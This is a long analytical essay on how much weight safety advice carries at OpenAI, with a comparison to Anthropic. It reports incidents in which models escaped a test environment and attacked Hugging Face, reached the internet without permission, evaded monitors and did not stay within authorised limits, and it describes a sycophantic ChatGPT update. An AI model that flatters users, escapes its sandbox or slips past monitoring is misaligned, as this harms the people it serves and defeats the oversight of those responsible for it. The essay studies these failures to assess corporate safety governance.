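Experienced staff try out each new model by talking to it, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they could not quantify their concern and nobody explicitly reported flattery. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because of the users' response.

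Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots and might have described the problem more precisely, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, and none of the launch tests measured flattery.

A user trial was unlikely to fill this gap. Suppose an update pleases 55% of users and leads one in 10,000 to make a harmful decision. A trial with 20,000 people would record 11,000 who liked the update and about two whom it harmed, and those two might also have clicked the thumbs-up. At the same rate, the update would harm 50,000 people among 500 million users.

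By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. Testers' doubts would then formally count in launch decisions, but outsiders will find the promise hard to check unless OpenAI holds back a model that users like.

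OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had overridden its own testers, so that part of its account is credible. It did not name the people who made the decision or say how many testers had doubts.

### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o had already caused a dispute before its first release in May 2024. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, but The Washington Post reported in July that testers had squeezed their evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one insider told the paper.

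Many of the employees had expected the model to pass, so their complaint was less about the result than about whether the tests could have changed anything. A longer test might well have reached the same conclusion, but a team that finishes testing just before a launch has no time to investigate or fix any danger it finds. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

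### Advertising and the order to concentrate on ChatGPT

In December 2025, as competition from Google increased, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to a memo described in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI delayed other projects, including advertising and software agents for shopping and health. The order shows how quickly the company could move resources to its core product. OpenAI postponed advertising for competitive reasons, so the delay is not evidence that safety concerns influenced the decision.

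Advertising soon returned, and in February 2026 the research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned over it. In a New York Times essay summarised by Tech Brew (2026), she argued that people had given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor" and compared OpenAI's direction with Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig feared that the company would abandon these promises once it depended on the revenue.

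Hitzig published her objection when OpenAI was already introducing the advertisements, so it could not have changed that decision. Her prediction concerns later years, so harmless advertisements in the first few months would not refute it. A better test would come when advertising revenue falls short of its target, as search revenue did at Google in 2019.

That same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The timing does not show who was right, but a dismissal soon after an objection may discourage colleagues from objecting, even if the objection was not the reason.

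### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in The New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further protections.

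The product aim was therefore to meet a release date, and the employees had taken their warnings directly to people who could act on them. The Times had seen messages containing the warnings, but its article is less clear about whether the reporters also saw the executives' replies or relied on the employees' account of them. The executives might have had technical reasons for thinking the existing protections were adequate, which a short quotation from an email exchange could leave out.

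OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had offered a different explanation. He suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies were struggling to measure everything they could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

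OpenAI's own investigation found organisational failures as well. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had noticed a model using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool then raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the models' activity crashed a shared service, the security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the models broke into Hugging Face less than a week later.

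Staff had therefore noticed the danger about six weeks before the attack, but their knowledge had not reached the people deciding whether testing could continue. OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

OpenAI's findings also support the two employees' warning in general terms. The company used software to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding, but not during the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved some of its monitoring after studying the attack.

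Customers had better protection than OpenAI's own test systems. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company had a good reason to remove some of these protections, which was to learn what the models could do, but a developer can still monitor a model closely while testing it without safeguards.

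People outside the company also had trouble getting its attention. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, told the Times that his report of a flaw exposing users' chats stalled in OpenAI's official reporting system. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. OpenAI fixed the flaw and said it had acted immediately on researchers' reports. Wardle's experience suggests that whether a warning got through could depend on whom the sender knew.

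### Two pauses and a shelved model

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI's own policies might already require it to pause development of the models. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety and put its largest planned training run on hold.

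The pause lasted two weeks, and the large run waited until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship. It still began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The company also wrote clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced, because a run must stop unless someone can show that it is safe.

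In September another model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review found earlier cases that had gone undetected. OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most advanced models while it investigated, and the Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered some testing and internal use. On 28 September, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

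The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's recent record that safety work can stop a product. Researchers found a problem before the planned public launch, and the company gave up the launch. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the lost revenue or its spending on the model. The commercial cost may have been limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could keep using it. The broader training pause may have been more expensive, since it could delay several later products.

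Executives also had other reasons to be cautious when they received the researchers' findings. Senators and journalists were already asking about the earlier attacks, and another one could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The same test results might have had less effect in March, when few people outside the company were worried about its internal tests.

### David Robinson and iterative deployment

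David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (reported in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He again called the culture broken in an interview with NPR's Scott Simon on 10 October.

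He mainly criticised iterative deployment, which OpenAI had argued for in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected AI to become powerful in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. In 2019, for example, it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

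Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He thought its new argument would favour releasing a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Robinson objected that releasing systems and repairing them afterwards makes occasional failures inevitable, and that these failures become more serious as the systems become more capable.

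Much depends on whether a company learns faster than the possible damage grows. Suppose the first system has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and experience halves that chance with each new system. If the damage from a failure doubles each time, the expected damage stays the same. If it grows tenfold, the expected damage grows fivefold. If a failure cannot be undone, nobody gets another chance to apply what they learned from it.

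The flattery update gives OpenAI's approach some support, since the company noticed the problem in real use and withdrew the update within days. The attack on Hugging Face counts against the approach less directly, because an unreleased model did most of the damage during internal tests. A stricter rule for public releases would not have prevented that. But the security team responded in a similar way on 5 July, repairing the faults it knew about and letting testing continue before anyone understood what the models had been doing.

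Robinson also described a later failure, apparently the one OpenAI disclosed in September. According to his essay, a monitor raised an alarm but did not stop the training run, and a person shut it down two and a half hours later. OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for its most severe alerts, although this may not have been one of them. Either way, OpenAI was still slow to stop a model in September, after tightening its procedures in August.

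He blamed this partly on professional culture. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with practical experience of preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns, and he wanted AI companies to hire such people. They might recognise a weak procedure faster than a machine-learning researcher would. But NASA had many people with experience of dangerous machines and still lost two shuttles, so experience alone would not be enough.

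OpenAI rejected his description. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," its spokesman told Reuters, and the company said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The events of August and September support the spokesman's statement, but they don't rebut Robinson's argument that OpenAI should have had stronger protections before it needed to pause.

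### Whether advice prevailed only after public failures

| Decision | Safety concern | Product aim | Result | Earlier public failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Possible misuse | No commercial product yet | Full release delayed | No |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests squeezed into a week | Launch date | Released | No |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Testers' impressions | A version that trial users liked | Released, then withdrawn | Not before release |
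| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees' emails | Release dates | No new protections, according to the employees | Not of this kind |
| Training, August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face and Astra's abilities | Faster model development | Two-week pause | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Results of internal tests | October release | Shelved | Yes, but with other models |

Since ChatGPT made OpenAI a large commercial company, its largest concessions to safety have followed public failures. OpenAI had earlier delayed the full release of GPT-2 without such a failure, when it had no core product to protect. This fits the idea that having a core product makes safety advice less influential. But OpenAI has also changed its view of how AI will develop, which could explain why it is now more willing to release models.

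Even after 2022, OpenAI sometimes delayed a product before anything had gone wrong. In June 2024, it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to refuse certain requests and partly to prepare its computers for the demand. Safety advice therefore sometimes prevailed without a public failure, although the known exceptions cost the company much less than the pauses of 2026.

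Outside pressure could also come before a failure. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. If a company slows a release after such a request, its own safety staff may have had little influence on the decision, or they may have been arguing for it for weeks.

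The public record probably understates how often safety advice worked, because after the attack reporters looked for warnings that executives had rejected rather than for advice that had worked.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who were unhappy with OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about its internal disputes. Some have resigned, while others still work there and speak anonymously. Employees who think the company followed their advice have less reason to talk to journalists. Managers who rejected a warning also have good reason to stay quiet, especially if the company might face a lawsuit.

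In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Lawfare published an argument that such departures are themselves a warning. By this reasoning, a researcher who believes that AI could be catastrophic would give up an excellent position for preventing catastrophe only if she had concluded that OpenAI would not support the work.

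But people leave for many reasons. Brundage left in 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, and still recommended working at OpenAI in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He thought careful people could influence the company's culture from inside. Robinson was less hopeful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. He also wrote that his former colleagues were clever, worked hard and tried to make good choices, which makes his criticism more persuasive.

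Insiders may know less than outsiders expect. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", meaning that each group saw only its own part. The two employees who emailed executives might not have known about every protection another team was planning, and an engineer who has never seen the company overrule a safety team may not have been in the meetings where such decisions were made. Confidentiality agreements also limit what insiders can say. Signatories of the 2024 open letter cited them when they gave few details, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out.

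The company's statements also have gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken over a German wiki site earlier that year, but only after Reuters reported it. Employees had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Simple facts can also be in dispute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and the company denied it.

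### Documents that could settle the disputes

A New Yorker investigation argued that OpenAI had abandoned its early safety commitments as it grew, according to Tech Brew. It used memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, its former safety lead. However, Sutskever had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor. Even if their memos and notes are accurate, they may leave out whatever the two men didn't consider important.

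The most useful document on the ignored warnings would be the complete email exchange, including anything the executives asked engineers to check. The security team's records from 5 July could show who approved restarting the tests and what they had been told. Drafts of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch schedule could show whether OpenAI abandoned its October date when the test results arrived or had already decided to delay for another reason.

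METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI safety, saw some of OpenAI's records and published their own report on the attack, but they concentrated on why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI's report remains the main published account of how its staff handled the warnings. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

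The 12 launches whose safety reports Robinson oversaw would be a good place to start a wider study, because a researcher could examine all of them, including those that caused no trouble. For each launch, the researcher could compare the date and design planned before the safety tests with what OpenAI eventually released. Interviews with the product managers could help explain why some findings affected a launch and others did not. The sample would be small. Even if safety findings had changed none of the 12 launches, the underlying rate of such changes could still plausibly be as high as 22%. An outside researcher would also need OpenAI's permission to see the documents, although a court or a congressional committee could demand them.

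## Who OpenAI's safety teams report to and who speaks for them at the top

David Robinson was OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware, but other people decided what to release. How much weight those people gave to safety may have depended on who led the safety teams and whom those leaders could reach.

### Teams that closed

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who had worked on safety and policy, and they founded Anthropic the following year. As vice-president of research, Amodei had been an ally near the top for people worried about safety. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

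In July 2023 OpenAI created Superalignment, a team to look for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, considered this a serious commitment because computing was the company's main expense.

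The promise covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that date, for use over four years, and did not include any it secured later. If the company had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, the team's five would be 2.5% of the total. OpenAI could have kept its promise while this research used a small share of its computing power.

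Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Leike resigned that month. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week without protest and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The company closed the team within days. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of its members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

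Superalignment did research and had no known power over releases. Two smaller teams gave advice. Miles Brundage led one of them, AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most valuable work. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its members elsewhere.

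Joshua Achiam had started leading the Mission Alignment team a month earlier. The team's job was to keep OpenAI's work and culture in line with its stated mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, reassigned its handful of members and made Achiam its chief futurist. The company described this as routine reorganisation, which is plausible for a firm that had grown so quickly. But a small advisory team depends heavily on its leader's access to executives, so it can do little if that person leaves or changes jobs.

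### Preparedness and Safety Systems

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, was closer to release decisions. It tested models for catastrophic dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but it could not stop a release itself. Under the company's first safety framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group used the test results to advise top management, whose decisions the board could reverse.

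OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders quickly. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to join a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither move at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the Safety Advisory Group now handled all safety governance and that several teams shared the preparedness work. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

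Neither Mądry nor Candela led the team for a full year, whereas William Moffett ran US naval aviation for almost 12 years. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, Sandhini Agarwal in 2025, also serves for only a year. OpenAI says rotation combines continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation could also make a chair reluctant to offend managers she might soon work for.

Safety Systems, which works on the models that OpenAI releases, had steadier leadership. Johannes Heidecke joined the company as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His career shows that safety staff at OpenAI could rise quickly, at least as far as the top safety post.

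### The July 2026 merger

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

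TechCrunch reported in 2024 that Weng had spent her last three months at OpenAI with the same title Glaese was later given, although Stan describes Glaese's post as new. By Stan's count, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

Glaese has the advantage of managing people who can change how a model is trained. She has also worked on safety herself, including on an experimental DeepMind chatbot trained to break fewer rules. But her job includes making research progress, so she has a conflict of interest if a safety finding would delay that research. Someone whose career depends on both safety and research progress only partly meets the definition of senior representation used here.

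By August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", no longer interim. She was still head of safety systems at the end of September, when she explained publicly why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Her statement shows that OpenAI wanted its head of safety to explain the decision. It does not show whether she made the decision or could have made it alone.

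### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

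Both sides agree that responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk went to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin's article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, which would mean that at least one person had the whole picture.

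Jain was also responsible for the rest of safety systems, so she may have had less time to combine the findings than a dedicated head would. OpenAI did not name a separate head of Preparedness in its reply. But the company had already divided this work among several teams in 2025, so the July change may have been modest. A list of the team's staff, budget and meetings before and after July would be better evidence of what changed than either side's wording.

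| Team | Leaders | Reported to | Power over releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | Sutskever was chief scientist | None known | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Brundage | Unclear | Advice | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Achiam | Unclear | Advice | Closed in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Mądry, Candela, Scandinaro | Jain, by August 2026 | Test results and advice | Disputed |
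| Safety Systems | Weng, Heidecke, Jain | Glaese, from July 2026 | Test results and advice | Still operating in September 2026 |

### Why the board could not remove Sam Altman

A board can dismiss the chief executive, so directors who care about safety can in principle do more for it than the head of any team. In November 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and most of its directors had no financial stake in the business. Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November.

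The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but too little support to keep him out. They accused him of a lack of candour without giving examples, so employees and investors had little reason to take their side. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Nearly all the employees threatened to go, which would have left the directors governing a company of perhaps 70 people. Sutskever changed his mind after three days and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Kokotajlo told Goldman that for him, the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety had "sealed the deal".

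It is unclear how much of the dispute was about safety. Salib wrote that the directors did not trust Altman to share information relevant to safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had a safety-related reason to dismiss him even if they did not object to any particular product.

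### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after closing Superalignment. At first it only made recommendations. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, led the committee, and Altman was a member. Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* overstated Altman's role by describing him as its head.

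Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just joined the board, became chairman. The company said the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release. These powers make it the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent safety authority.

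No public record shows the committee using this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns and did not mention a ruling by the committee. A year after Kolter's interview, the committee still had an oversight role under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Safety Advisory Group could review the company's decisions.

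An unused power can still have an effect, since managers may withdraw a doubtful model before the committee meets, but it can also be a formality. The committee would need less support to delay one product by a month than the directors needed to dismiss Altman, so their failure in 2023 does not show that the committee would fail. But its members have other jobs and, like the directors in 2023, must rely on the company for most of their information.

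### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to preserve monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning and notice when it plans to misbehave. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, made the term popular.

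Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had followed the company's norms at the time, while it was still working out its rules for the investigation. They denied leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers and some directors informed.

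Each of the three described a different reason for dismissal. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard, orally, was how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that they had put safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

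Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her inbox. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the researchers had violated policies more than once,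 and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific examples.

Both sides could be sincere. If the rules on talking to METR were changing during the investigation, Korbak might have thought a message was part of his job, while a manager reading it later saw a violation. Comparing the message with the policy in force that day could show who was right about Korbak, but it would not settle the other two cases. The company may also have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. OpenAI employees have made similar complaints before. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary on the case, the blogger thezvi recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had dismissed him on a pretext after he took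 security concerns to the board.

The three also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors in the company, to preserve monitorability, and to set clear rules for working with safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. As thezvi pointed out, it would probably have said this whatever it thought, so its later conduct is better evidence.

The three had feared in particular that the company would use their dismissal to drop METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups that would work inside the company. However, thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme fell short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. For example, Apollo Research, another of the four, can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information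 or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues may now avoid outside groups as a precaution. According to Korbak, the head of safety also delivered the news. In such a dispute, the executive who is supposed to speak for safety staff may also have to discipline them.

### Testing whether seniority brings influence

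The Superalignment team offers the best evidence that seniority matters. OpenAI promised the team computing power while Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, sat on the board. He lost his seat in November 2023, and Leike complained that computing power was scarce in the months before May 2024. This is roughly what one would expect if safety teams lose influence when their leaders are no longer among the decision-makers.

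Sutskever remained chief scientist until he left, so a senior title alone was not enough to preserve his influence. He may have lost it because he had tried to remove Altman, rather than because of his rank. ChatGPT was also growing and needed the same chips as safety research. Amodei held a senior research post in 2020 and still chose to leave.

In six decisions since 2024, however, safety advice prevailed at least partly in one of the four made before the merger and in both of those made after it. Before the merger, while Weng or Heidecke led safety systems, OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week, released the update that flattered users and, according to two employees, added no protections after they emailed about monitoring. It also delayed GPT-4o's voice feature, partly for safety reasons. After the merger, it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

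Six decisions are too few to prove that the merger made a difference, and they are not a representative sample. If three of the six were concessions to safety and the merger had no effect, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both later decisions were concessions. Including the decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September would weaken the contrast between earlier and later decisions.

It isn't clear that safety had its own chief in the earlier period either. Heidecke had a safety job, but Stan's account suggests that he too may have worked under a research lead for some of that time. He also had limited control over how executives interpreted the rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous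 and that its safety report had clarified it, according to Nolan (2026). The published report would look the same whether a head of safety had agreed with that reading or argued against it.

Above all, too much changed in the summer of 2026 to isolate the merger's effect. The attack on Hugging Face began the day after news of the merger came out, so nobody could observe the new structure in normal conditions. OpenAI announced the merger before it knew its own models were responsible, so the attack cannot have caused it. Within three months, the company had a new head of safety, much more capable models, new monitoring rules, a reorganised Preparedness team, and questions from senators. Any of these could have made executives more cautious. Nothing that has happened at OpenAI rules out an admirer's claim that Glaese deserves credit for the pauses, or a critic's claim that a separate safety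 chief would have prevented the attack.

Competition could matter more than any of these changes. In WBOI's interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a good one. Asked how seriously OpenAI took safety, she said that the whole industry was in a race and that the same doubt applied to every company with a rival close behind. Her view carries some weight because she had voted to dismiss Altman and had little reason to excuse his company.

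California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, OpenAI's reporting lines cannot be the main cause of the problem, although they may still affect how fast the company responds to it.

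The lawsuit could eventually produce a larger sample than six decisions. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A researcher who had the date of each incident and the amount of testing each month could compare the incident rate before and after the merger. The comparison could be misleading, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since August and may now be recording incidents it would previously have missed.

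## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared

OpenAI's main rivals differ from it in ways that might affect how much influence safety work has. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sees no need for a safety department. This section compares what each company sells and to whom, which profession founded or dominates it, who argues for safety among its senior leaders, and what it did when safety conflicted with a product.

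### What Anthropic sells and who started it

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Former employees told her that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Most early staff were already worried about advanced AI, and many came from the effective altruism movement.

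Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay each time they use its Claude models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $41 million in all of 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Almost half of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude to their cloud customers, according to Alba, Torrence and Day's *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026).

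A bank that uses Claude to write software will care more about leaked data and deleted files than about whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Charging by use gives Anthropic a financial reason to build models that can work alone for hours, because those models process more text than a model that answers one question.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to go ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, succeeding another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder can disagree with the chief executive more easily than an outside hire could. But a chief science officer is also responsible for building better models, and the NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New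 Kind Of AI Hazard* put each founder's wealth at about $20 billion after the company's flotation in November 2026. The post therefore gives safety only part of the senior representation it needs.

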